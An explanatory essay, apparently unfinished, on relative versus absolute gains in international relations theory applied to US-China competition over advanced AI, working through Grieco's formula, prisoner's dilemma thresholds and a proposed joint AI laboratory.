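# Relative and Absolute Gains Between States in the Age of Advanced AI

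## What relative and absolute gains are, and what advanced AI adds

A state can judge an agreement with another state by its absolute gain or its relative gain. Its absolute gain is how much better off it is than before, whatever others gain. Its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than a rival does from the same agreement. Scholars of international relations have argued since about 1980 over which standard governments use, because the answer affects how much cooperation to expect between states that do not trust each other. Advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work and so greatly speed up growth and research, gives them reason to revisit the question.

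Suppose two states, A and B, each have an economy of 100, and they consider a deal that would add 50 to A's economy and 100 to B's. If A cares only about absolute gains, it should sign, since its economy would grow by half. But if it cares about relative gains, it has a reason to refuse. Its share of the combined economy would fall from 50% to about 43% (150 out of 350), and it would go from matching B's output to having three quarters of it. If A refuses, both economies stay at 100, so A gives up a gain of 50 to remain B's equal. This can make sense if A is worried about what B might do with its new wealth.

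The Open University's course page *Relative gains* applies the contrast to China and the United States. Either government might give up some economic growth because the other would grow more, or turn down a gain in trade because it fears the other's advance in security.

One can measure a relative gain as a difference (A gets 50 less than B) or as a change in shares (A loses about seven percentage points). When the states start out unequal, a state can gain on one measure and lose on the other. Suppose A starts at 300 and B at 100, and a deal adds 90 to A and 50 to B. A gains more than B, but its share falls from 75% to 72%. Rival states seldom start out equal, so a government that cares about its relative position also has to decide which measure matters to it.

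### Anarchy and the two schools

In this literature, anarchy means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements or protect them, not disorder. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, pointed out that this condition never changes but its results vary widely, from wars and arms races to concerts of powers and arms control. Under anarchy, states have no way to make a promise binding. A company can sue a partner that breaks a contract, but if B promises A never to spend its extra income on weapons, no authority can hold B to that promise.

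Neorealism is the theory that anarchy makes states put security first and watch their position relative to others. Kenneth Waltz set it out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). *Reckless States and Realism*, by John Mearsheimer, another leading neorealist, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions: states are the key actors and have no higher authority over them, and their primary motive is to survive. Waltz deduced that such states will care greatly about the balance of power and will try to be somewhat stronger than their potential rivals. If each state in the 50/100 deal spends 5% of its output on its armed forces, both spend 5 before the deal, and afterwards A spends 7.5 and B spends 10. A is then less safe than before, despite spending more, because B outspends it. Waltz held, in a passage that the Open University quotes, that even large gains on both sides will not bring cooperation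 "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". Realists also worry that if A comes to rely on goods that B can withhold, B can put pressure on A without attacking it.

Neoliberal institutionalism is the theory that self-interested states can cooperate under anarchy with the help of institutions. (Its short name, "neoliberal", has nothing to do here with free-market economic policy.) In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepted the realists' premises, including that states are rational egoists who consider only their own welfare, but denied that pessimism about cooperation follows from them. He distinguished cooperation from harmony, in which each state's selfish policies happen to suit the others and nobody has to adjust. Cooperation starts with conflicting policies, which governments then coordinate to bring into line, so a trade dispute is not evidence against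 it. Keohane expected substantial cooperation among the advanced market economies, a friendlier group than one containing both the United States and China.

An egoist in Keohane's sense signs the deal because 150 is more than 100, and ignores B's 200. *After Hegemony* does note that governments may want "positional goods" such as high status, and may then resist a deal that benefits everyone but helps others more. The book's main argument does not depend on that motive, however, and realists later attacked the book on this point.

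### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Both schools used the prisoner's dilemma to illustrate the problem with anarchy. In Keohane's version, a district attorney questions two partners in crime separately. If both keep silent, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days.

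A common version, which appears in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaces the prison terms with points. A's points come first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma can be illustrated with a trade pact. Two governments, A and B, have promised to keep their markets open, and either can defect by imposing a tariff. If B keeps its promise, A gets 3 by keeping its own and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks its promise, A gets 0 by staying open and 1 by closing. A does better by defecting in either case, and B reasons the same way, so they get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the payoffs their usual names: the temptation (5), the reward (3), the punishment (1) and the sucker's payoff (0). Only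 their order matters for the dilemma, so Keohane's numbers, 4, 3, 2 and 1, work just as well. The game is "one-shot" because the players meet once, with no later round in which to punish a cheat. Neoliberals base much of their case on what happens when the players meet again.

Each player in this game cares only about its own points, not about relative gains, and cooperation fails because neither can rely on the other's promise. In the 50/100 deal, A might trust B completely and still refuse, because A is worried about what happens if B keeps its word. An inspector who caught cheating would therefore help the two governments with their tariffs but could not resolve A's objection to the 50/100 deal.

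Concern for position can make the dilemma worse, though. If each player cares only about the margin between its own score and the other's, mutual cooperation (3 minus 3) and mutual defection (1 minus 1) are both worth zero, while a lone defector finishes 5 points ahead of its victim. The game is then zero-sum, meaning one side's gain always equals the other's loss, so there is no joint benefit for an institution to protect. Real states presumably fall somewhere between this extreme and Keohane's egoists.

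### The dispute from 1979 to 1993

Waltz's 1979 book set the terms of the debate, and in 1984 Keohane tried to reach a more hopeful conclusion from much the same premises. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied for the realists that the neoliberals had misunderstood anarchy by treating it mainly as a problem of cheating. For realists, anarchy also means that nobody will protect a state from a partner that has grown too strong, so unequal gains can stop a deal that both sides would have honoured. Grieco also wrote a formula for how much a state minds a rival's gain.

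Earlier writers had mostly traced the disagreement to different assumptions about what states want. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) used a simple game-theoretic model to trace it to the constraints that states face. When those constraints change, the same state can go from caring little about relative gains to caring a great deal. Many of the differences between the schools are then special cases of one model. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Duncan Snidal (1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but that it matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with, and even less if there are more than two competitors. David Baldwin's *Neoliberalism, Neorealism, and World Politics* (1993) collects the articles by Grieco, Powell and Snidal with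 several older ones, and includes a chapter on how the United States responded to Japanese industrial policy.

Some political scientists think the whole dispute was a mistake. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post by a university teacher of the subject, argues that each school assumed a different preference and then debated the assumptions, which no observation can settle. The post credits a 1994 article by Robert Powell with resolving this problem. Powell treats concern for relative gains as an effect of a state's security environment, so its strength has to be explained rather than assumed. This seems right, and it makes the question about AI easier to handle, because one can ask how AI would affect that environment.

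The other complaint, which the post takes from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, is that all gains are relative. States must divide whatever they bargain over, so more for one means less for the other. For example, when China and India agreed in 1993 to respect the existing line on their disputed border, China kept the territory it held and India got less than it wanted, regardless of any goodwill that followed.

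That fits a border better than it fits the 50/100 deal, which creates 150 of new output. Only the split of the 150 is a pure contest. B could settle A's objection by giving A 25, which would leave both at 175 and A's share at 50%. So relative gains should cause the most trouble where the parties cannot easily transfer the benefits, and technical skill is harder to transfer than money.

### What advanced AI changes

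Economists usually attribute long-run growth to new ideas, and say that the supply of ideas depends on how many people are looking for them. Population and training limit the number of researchers, and there is evidence that in many fields each researcher now finds less than before. AI could remove the limit on numbers, because a developer can copy a working AI system but not a scientist. Growth might then be far faster than any on record.

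How much AI would speed up economic growth is disputed. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compares two futures for an economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only assists people. In "Agent World", it can replace them in both research and production, and people can add more of it as needed. Across many simulations with varied assumptions, Agent World grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. The study variously puts Agent World's economy in 2045 at three times, 3.6 times and nearly four times the size of Tool World's. A steady lead of 3.8 points a year would only about double its relative size in twenty years, so the higher averages are probably raised largely by a few runs with explosive growth. In some runs, Agent World ends up larger by several orders of magnitude.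 In about 2% of runs, it grows more slowly than Tool World because its agents are inefficient and short of computing power. All these results assume that the AI is safe and does what its makers intend, which Sytsma treats as unproven.

Other estimates vary widely. Sytsma reports that in 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu put the effect of AI at 0.10 to 0.16 percentage points of extra growth over a decade, which would hardly show in the statistics. William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a runaway acceleration was not imminent, though possible in the longer term. At the high end, economists and AI researchers such as Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu have studied scenarios of explosive growth. As Charles Jones framed it in 2024, the main question is whether human labour remains a bottleneck. If some steps of research still need people, those steps set the pace and growth stays manageable,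 but if AI can in effect reproduce its own research effort, human labour no longer limits growth. These estimates all predate the AI systems of late 2026, so the low ones in particular deserve less weight than they did. They also don't show how rival states would divide the gains.

The division of gains matters more when they have military uses. Wealth has always paid for armies, and governments have long given up some of it for safety. Keohane recalls that Adam Smith praised the Navigation Acts, which reserved much of England's sea trade for its own ships, because he thought defence mattered more than opulence. But a state that earns more from selling wheat must still tax the income, buy weapons and train soldiers, and its neighbours can watch it do so. Gains from AI may become military power much more directly. A model that finds flaws in a company's software can find them in an enemy's,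 and a data centre used to design medicines one week can be used for weapons work the next. In the 50/100 deal, A would want to know whether B's 100 is grain or computing power.

The two states that matter most here, the United States and China, are close in AI capability, with the United States ahead. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models whose weights anyone can download are Chinese, and they trail the American models by some months. The leading companies also have stronger systems that they have not released, so outsiders cannot see the full gap.

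Whether a few months matter depends partly on the growth rate. If two economies follow the same path six months apart, growth of 3% a year leaves the leader about 1.5% larger, and growth of 30% leaves it about 14% larger. (A delay in building models need not become an equal delay in output, so this is only an illustration.)

If the deal were a hundred times bigger, it would add 5,000 to A and 10,000 to B. A would become 51 times as rich as it was, but its share of the total would fall to about a third, and B would have almost twice A's resources. The engineer and writer Eric Drexler argues that abundance weakens the motive to fight over shares, which would give A a reason to relax. But A could also see its smaller share as a reason for alarm. The questions are therefore whether much larger gains weaken a state's concern with its relative position, and when that concern still dominates.

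## The neorealist view: states guard their position

A neorealist would expect A to hesitate over the 50/100 deal, and just as much if both gains were a hundred times larger. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz argued that an insecure state has to ask who will gain more, not only whether both sides will gain, because the side that gains more may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. His example was a two-to-one split, as in the 50/100 deal.

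This argument holds even if B is not hostile and A is not envious, as long as A cannot rule out trouble later.

### From anarchy to concern for position

Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, set out the premises as a list of five:

1. No authority stands above states.
2. Every state has some offensive military capability, so it can hurt others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions, and friendly intentions can change.
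4. The most basic aim of states is to survive as sovereign states.
5. States think strategically about how to survive, although they sometimes miscalculate, partly because rivals hide their strength and their aims.

As Mearsheimer points out, none of these makes states compete by itself, and wanting to survive is a purely defensive aim. States compete because of the combination. B can hurt A, A cannot be sure that B will never want to, and there is no authority A can call for help if B attacks. Since A wants to survive and plans ahead, it prepares for an attack that may never come. Whether its preparations are adequate depends on B's strength as well as its own. For example, 500 fighter aircraft are plenty against 100 but far too few against 2,000. So when a deal would strengthen both states, A has to compare its own gain with B's.

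Applying this argument to a trade deal requires the further premise that B can turn economic gains into military strength. Mearsheimer does not list this premise, perhaps because few people would deny it over the long run. But the speed and ease of the conversion matter a great deal, and the neorealist case gets its strongest support from how directly AI can be turned into military power.

Mearsheimer also stresses that a state that misjudges a rival may be conquered, a worse fate than the bankruptcy a company risks when it misjudges a competitor. Even a small chance of war can therefore outweigh a large gain. Alliances don't remove the worry entirely. When Germany reunified at the end of the Cold War, Britain and France immediately began to think about the dangers of a united Germany, even though they had been West Germany's close allies for almost forty-five years.

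In *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, Slenzok argues that Mearsheimer's premises about uncertain intentions, survival and rationality are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions. Slenzok attributes this to Mearsheimer's neglect of economics, which leads him to treat national survival as an absolute goal. This is a good objection to the strongest version of the argument. If survival took absolute priority, no gain could compensate A for the slightest extra danger, and governments would keep buying weapons until they could afford nothing else. Real governments accept some danger in return for schools and pensions. A weaker version, in which states give up some wealth for some safety, withstands this objection but leaves open how much they would give up.

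### How much power states want

Realists disagree about how much power states want. Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the generation before Waltz, thought that statesmen always seek more power for its own sake. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz treats power as a means and holds that a state can have too much or too little of it. A weak state tempts others to attack, while a very strong one frightens them into arming and joining forces against it. A sensible state therefore tries first to keep the position it has.

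Grieco calls such a state a "defensive positionalist". Its fundamental goal in any relationship, he writes in a passage quoted in Lieshout's *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". It will stay out of an arrangement, leave it or limit its commitment if it thinks its partners are gaining more, even when its own gains are large.

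Mearsheimer goes further, arguing that a state is safer the greater its military advantage. It should therefore seek as much power over its rivals as it can get, and ideally become the hegemon, the one state that dominates the rest. He calls this position "offensive realism" and counts Waltz and Grieco as defensive realists.

A defensive state wants to avoid falling behind and could accept parity in AI, so two such states might agree to stay level if each could check on the other. An offensive state would be dissatisfied with parity and would keep seeking a lead. Even an ambitious government has a reason to hold back, because, as Waltz warned, other states may turn against one that pulls too far ahead. But that reason weakens if the lead is so large that opposition would be useless, and some writers expect advanced AI to give its owner such a lead.

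### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the defensive state's attitude in a formula:

U = v − k(w − v)

Here v is the state's own gain, w is its partner's gain, and U is how much the state values the deal. The positional weight, k, is how much the state minds a gap between the two gains. If k is 0, U equals v, and the state is Keohane's egoist. If k is 1, each unit by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's own reduces U by one unit.

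For A in the 50/100 deal, U is 50 − 50k, which is positive as long as k is below 1. To get a general rule, count having no deal as zero, so that A accepts when U is above zero:

v > k(w − v)

(1 + k)v > kw

v/w > k/(1 + k)

So if B gains something, A accepts only if the ratio of its own gain to B's is higher than k/(1 + k). The table shows what the rule implies for different values of k.

| k | k/(1 + k) | What A must gain if B gains 100 | A's answer to the 50/100 deal |
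|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | More than 0 | Accepts |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | More than 20 | Accepts |
| 1 | 0.50 | More than 50 | Indifferent |
| 3 | 0.75 | More than 75 | Refuses |
| 9 | 0.90 | More than 90 | Refuses |

The threshold never quite reaches 1, so even a very anxious state accepts a deal in which both sides gain equally.

The formula is milder than Grieco's prose, in which states refuse any deal that gives their partners more. Lieshout gives the example of a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to its partner. Under the prose version the first state would refuse, but with k at 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout concludes that the formula does not represent the realist view properly. The prose may instead be too strong, since a government that refused every deal in which its partner gained slightly more would sign very few deals.

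Lieshout's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Grieco judges a deal by the gap between the partners' gains and overlooks what would happen without the deal. Suppose a third state is about to destroy A, and only an alliance with B can prevent it. A should join even if B gains far more, because the alternative is much worse than gaining nothing. An agreement to slow down AI development might be similar. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) notes that a loss of control over a very capable system would threaten both its developer and the developer's rival.

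The formula also implies behaviour that is hard to call "defensive". Suppose a trade embargo gives A a gain of −10 and B a gain of −100. Then U is −10 + 90k, which is positive whenever k is above about 0.11. A state that cares even moderately about its position would therefore accept a loss to hurt its rival. Grieco thought that a gap against the state matters more than a gap in its favour, but the formula weights both equally, so it describes something closer to Mearsheimer's state.

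Under this rule, the size of the deal does not affect whether A accepts it, which is the rule's most important feature for the question about AI. If the deal adds 5,000 to A and 10,000 to B, the ratio is still one half, and A still accepts only if k is below 1. Bigger gains matter only if they change k or how the two states divide them. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites an older and more hopeful view from the political scientist Ernst Haas, who wrote in the 1960s that West European governments had largely stopped arguing over their shares of the total and now argued over how to increase it. A neorealist can reply that these governments were allies who shared a powerful enemy, which would have kept k low however fast their economies grew.

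That reply fits Grieco's view of k, which he thought was always above zero, even between allies, but varied. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of study notes on Grieco's later book, k is lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher when a state is in relative decline or its partner could easily convert gains into military strength. The United States and China are rivals, and gains in AI are easy to convert. By Grieco's reasoning, k should be high when they negotiate over AI, and much higher than when they negotiate over soybeans.

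### Does k assume the answer?

Critics object that Grieco's formula begs the question, since setting k above zero assumes that states mind a partner's larger gain. Grieco also did not provide a way to calculate k. Halás, in *Post Scriptum on Relative and Absolute Gains*, calls this a gap in the original debate and tries to fill it. Without an independent measure of k, the formula can fit any outcome, because one can conclude afterward that k was low if A signed and high if A refused.

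Grieco has a partial defence. The claims about allies, decline and military uses predict where k should be higher, and Grieco tested the theory on the trade rules of the Tokyo Round. One can also treat k as shorthand for the argument from anarchy, so that it measures how likely B is to turn its gains against A and how much damage B could do. But k should then fall to zero when B cannot use its gains against A, so the claim that k is always above zero needs evidence. The objection therefore shows that k does not explain why a state behaves as it does, which is what Powell tries to explain, but k is still useful for describing how the state behaves.

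Halás also wanted a formula that distinguishes between different distributions of capabilities, which Grieco's does not. In the earlier case, A starts at 300 and B at 100, and a deal adds 90 to A and 50 to B. Grieco's formula gives 90 + 40k, so A accepts at any value of k. But A's share of the total falls from 75% to 72%, which would give a leader that watches its share a reason to refuse.

### Fear of cheating and fear of unequal gains

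Grieco's complaint that the neoliberals worried about cheating and overlooked unequal gains had some support from their own side. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* points to an admission by Arthur Stein, one of the theorists it criticises, that the usual assumption about absolute gains is a liberal view of self-interest rather than a mercantilist one. (Mercantilists thought of trade as a contest between states.)

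Inspections cannot fix unequal gains, so the parties have to change the terms. If A's k is 2, it refuses the 50/100 deal, but it will accept if B hands over slightly more than 10 of its gain, which leaves A with just over 60 and B with just under 90. Knowt gives a real example of such a side payment: Ireland and Italy received subsidies for joining the European Monetary System, an exchange-rate arrangement centred on the German mark. Grieco also recommended escape clauses, which let a state commit knowing it can leave if the gap grows dangerous.

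The two fears often occur together. A state worries about cheating partly because the cheater may gain an advantage over it. Mearsheimer thinks the danger is greatest with weapons, where a sudden shift in the balance could let the cheater win decisively. Under a limit on the computing power that each country may use to train AI, each side would fear that the other was secretly training a larger system. Good inspections might settle that fear, but the leader might still object that the limit gave the follower time to catch up, and the follower might object that it froze the leader's advantage.

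Joint work on AI safety raises similar problems. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a leading state may refuse to take part because the work could help its rival narrow the gap. Safety research can also produce more capable systems, or make existing ones fit for uses that were previously too risky. If A shares a method for making AI more reliable, B can use that method in military systems without breaking any promise. An escape clause would be little use because A could stop sharing new methods but could not take back those it had already shared.

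Neorealists accept that rivals sometimes cooperate. Mearsheimer cites the arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as proof that they do so when a deal roughly matches the existing distribution of power and addresses the fear of cheating. States also cooperate against third parties, as Germany and the Soviet Union did against Poland in 1939, though that example shows that such cooperation may not last.

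### The same argument about AI

Some recent writing on AI starts from much the same premises. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes a world with no central authority, in which threats can appear unexpectedly and a state cannot count on help. It concludes that states "seek to preserve their relative power", and says that necessity drives this competition rather than a desire to dominate, a view closer to Grieco's than to Mearsheimer's.

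They then argue that AI gives states more reason to guard their position. A large collection of capable AI agents can do the work of a skilled workforce, so a country's power may come to depend on how good its AI is and how many advanced chips it has to run it on. AI might also produce what they call superweapons. A state could use a cyberweapon that wrecked infrastructure to subdue rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A way to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to shoot down every missile, might end deterrence and give one state a "strategic monopoly" on power.

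A state that expected its rival to reach that point might act first. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect the leading powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. This is Waltz's point about excessive strength, except that rivals must act before a state becomes that strong. They also think that states share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, which is consistent with the acceptance rule because neither power would gain much more than the other from it.

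Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, write a state's security as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (psi) measures the intensity of the rivalry. Most of their paper is about a different problem, that AI makes work cheap to carry out while people's capacity to check it remains scarce.

This is Grieco's formula in another form. Grieco's U can be rewritten as (1 + k)v − kw. Dividing by 1 + k, which is always positive and so never changes which deals the state accepts, gives

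v − ψw, where ψ = k/(1 + k)

A k of 1 corresponds to a ψ of 0.5, and as k grows without limit, ψ approaches 1. So ψ is also the threshold in the acceptance rule. Grieco's formula measures gains and this one measures levels of capability, but a deal that adds v to A's capability and w to B's changes A's security by v − ψw. Using capability also has the advantage that richer harvests in B count against A only if B can turn them into power, as the argument from anarchy implies.

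Catalini and colleagues conclude that the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state cuts its effort on alignment (making AI do what people intend) to the minimum it can get away with, which is less than would be best for the world. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose each state has a capability of 10 if it tests its AI carefully and 14 if it skips the tests, and each state that skips them causes accidents that take 3 from each state. With ψ at 0.5, the results are as follows, with A's first in each cell.

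| | B tests | B skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A skips tests** | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state does better by skipping the tests whatever the other does, so both skip them and get 1 each instead of the 5 each they would get by testing. Two states with no rivalry (ψ = 0) would also face a dilemma, because each bears only part of the harm from its own accidents. They would get 8 each by skipping and 10 each by testing, so they would lose 2 each by racing, while the rivals lose 4 each. Rivalry makes the race more wasteful because each state's extra capability partly cancels the other's. If the harm from accidents were only 1.5, the states without a rivalry would be right to skip the tests, and would get 11 each instead of 10. The rivals would skip them too, but would get 4 each instead of 5.

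## The neoliberal view: institutions make shared gains possible

In the testing game, each government chose once, so neither could respond if the other skipped its tests. Real governments deal with each other year after year, and each can base its behaviour next year on what the other does now. Neoliberals see cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation between self-interested states, and think repeated dealing, monitoring and links between issues can often overcome it.

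The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed how this could work in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit computer programs, which played the prisoner's dilemma against one another many times. The winner, tit for tat, was one of the simplest. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won on total points because so many opponents ended up cooperating with it. But tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so a state that cared only about finishing ahead of its rival would have no reason to use it.

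### When repeated play deters cheating

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each cooperates until the other defects, then always defects. Let δ (delta) be the weight a state puts on the next round compared with the present one. It can reflect how impatient the state is or how likely a next round is, and the two interpretations are mathematically equivalent (Hilbe 2018).

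If A keeps cooperating, it gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. So cooperation lasts if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

A cheat gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each later round, so all the later rounds together must count for at least as much as the present one. (Tit for tat punishes more mildly and needs a weight of two thirds. Below that, a state does better by alternating between defection and cooperation.)

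None of this allows for concern about position. If each state values its own payoff minus ψ times its rival's, mutual cooperation is worth 3 − 3ψ and mutual defection 1 − ψ. Cheating a cooperator is still worth 5, because the victim gets nothing. The threshold becomes

δ ≥ (2 + 3ψ)/(4 + ψ)

The last column of the table shows the average number of rounds the states must expect to play if δ is the chance of another round.

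| ψ | Value of mutual cooperation | Value of mutual defection | Lowest δ for cooperation | Rounds expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 24.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

Cooperation fails completely only at ψ = 1, where the game is zero-sum. Below that, rivalry increases the patience states need to cooperate. Busch and Reinhardt (1993), in *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, reached a similar result with an Axelrod-style tournament whose payoffs reflected concern for relative position. Cooperation could emerge even when that concern was strong, provided that enough strategies retaliated against cheats. They concluded that realists had overstated their case. However, two states developing advanced AI may be less sure of the repeated encounters that a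 tournament guarantees.

The threshold is a ratio of differences between payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 1,000 or adding the same amount to each doesn't change it. If AI made both states vastly richer whether or not they kept their promises, cooperation would be no easier to sustain. It would be easier if cooperation became more valuable relative to cheating. At ψ = 0.5, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.67. In the testing game, which had the same ψ, a state that skipped its tests gained only 1 at first and would lose 4 in each later round, so the threshold was only 0.2.

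### What institutions add

These thresholds assume that A discovers B's cheating after one round. If B can hide it for four rounds, the threshold for states with no concern for position rises from 0.5 to 0.84, so monitoring matters a great deal. In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, a reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin (1995) make information central to the neoliberal case. Realists expect states to prepare for the worst, but Keohane and Martin answer that a state with better information can prepare for less than the worst, and that this applies to security as much as to trade.

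Some rules are much easier to monitor than others. Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution, which found that compliance depended on the type of rule. Rules about which tanks ships could use greatly reduced deliberate discharges. Inspectors can check a tank while the ship is in port, but they have to catch a discharge at sea. For AI, the equivalent of the tank would probably be the data centre, since it is easier to count chips than to find out what they are computing.

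Institutions can also help states link one issue to another. During the Falklands War in 1982, Britain wanted its partners in the European Community to keep up sanctions against Argentina, which reduced their trade. Martin found that the Community helped mainly by tying the sanctions to a separate argument over members' budget contributions, which gave Britain something to bargain with. Outside the Community, only Commonwealth countries and the United States gave Britain significant support, and the United States waited until fighting had broken out. Linkage also gives states more ways to retaliate, because a state cheated on one issue can withdraw cooperation on another.

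States tend to create institutions when they already want to cooperate, so it is hard to tell how much institutions achieve by themselves. Keohane and Martin admit that no ideal test exists, and suggest looking for cases in which conditions change quickly while the institution stays the same. NATO is close to such a case. Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that it might well break up without a Soviet threat, but five years later it was preparing to take in new members. That counts against his prediction, although NATO's members had been allies for decades. Keohane argued that international regimes, the rules and expectations that states share in some field, are easier to maintain than to create. That helps explain why NATO lasted, but it is less encouraging for AI, where the United States and China would have to create most of the rules.

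### Unequal gains and side payments

*Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* had accused neoliberals of ignoring unequal gains. Keohane and Martin reply that states care about relative gains in some conditions and not in others, so the useful question is when they do. They point to the number of major powers and to whether military technology favours attack or defence. They note that Mearsheimer also accepted that states worry less about relative gains when aggressive war is unlikely, as when each side has nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. They also cite Snidal for the claim that relative gains matter little when the possible gains from cooperation are substantial. On the arithmetic above, "substantial" must mean large compared with the gains from cheating.

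This brings them close to Grieco, who also thought that k varied. The remaining dispute is over how much institutions can do when k is high.

Keohane and Martin think institutions can help states cooperate by publishing figures on who is gaining what, such as each alliance member's military spending, and by helping to even out the gains over time. Institutions can also help states choose among several possible agreements when each state prefers a different one. Without an obvious candidate to settle on, such as an equal split, the states may reach no agreement.

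In the 50/100 deal, suppose both states have a ψ of 0.75 and B offers A part of its gain. A will sign if it receives more than about 14, and B will sign if it gives up less than about 36. At ψ = 0.9, the range of transfers both accept narrows to between about 21 and 29. An even split leaves each with 75, which both prefer to no deal as long as ψ is below 1. So if the states can transfer benefits freely and their rivalry is less than total, unequal gains need not stop any deal that produces a joint gain.

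Realists reasonably reply that some benefits are hard to transfer, and that money poorly compensates a state for a rival's new weapon. If B pays in instalments, A depends on another promise that nobody can enforce, and B has less reason to keep that promise as B grows stronger. Information doesn't always reassure A either, because accurate figures could show that B is pulling ahead even faster than A feared.

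### A joint AI laboratory

Some writers think AI competition should be easier to manage than the prisoner's dilemma suggests. In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does best to hunt the stag if everyone else does, so the hunters need trust more than punishment. Babic and Wong recommend international institutions that can settle disputes. They argue in part that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, but this doesn't determine the payoffs. Suppose half of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit is worth 3, and a hunter who pursues the stag alone gets nothing. At ψ = 0.5, sharing the stag is worth only 2, while taking a rabbit and leaving the other hunter with nothing is worth 3. With these numbers, concern for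 position turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma whenever ψ is above 0.25.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, argue that the United States and China should obtain transformative AI at the same time to preserve the balance of power between them. They reject an agreement to forgo it because, while a country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, a country that gave up advanced AI would also lose the medicines and economic growth it would bring.

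Because copying software costs almost nothing, whichever country was ahead could also remove its lead by giving the other its best model. But a government might hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore propose that the two countries jointly run the best AI laboratory in the world, so that each knows it has access to the most advanced models.

The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one (the proposed pair is OpenAI and DeepSeek). Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and it would aim to have the world's largest stock of computing power. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the finished models roughly equally, because a country with 1/10,000 as much computing power could run only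 1/10,000 as many copies. An earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), also proposes one American and one Chinese chief executive, equal control, and equal shares of the profits through taxation.

This is designed to deal with unequal gains as well as cheating. But equal shares would preserve the balance of power only if the two countries were equal to begin with. Suppose a race would leave the winner with a capability of 1,000 and the loser with 800, while the laboratory would give both 1,000. At ψ = 0.5, winning the race is worth 600 to a state, losing it is worth 300, and the laboratory is worth 500. A state with an even chance of winning should prefer the laboratory, since the race is worth 450 to it on average, but a state with more than a two-thirds chance should race.

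Goldstein and Salib make the same point with a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead in a ten-mile race might reasonably run, but two runners at the starting line should call it off. The argument is strongest for states that dislike risk or expect a race to end in war, and weaker for the United States, which is ahead. China could try to compensate the United States for its lead by accepting less than half of the computing power or conceding something on another issue.

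They also argue that when two competitors are level, the first steps ahead bring the smallest rewards, and the rival can match them. This seems to overlook that if each step makes the next more valuable, a government that plans ahead will want the first step for the sake of the later ones.

### Observing and evening out the gains

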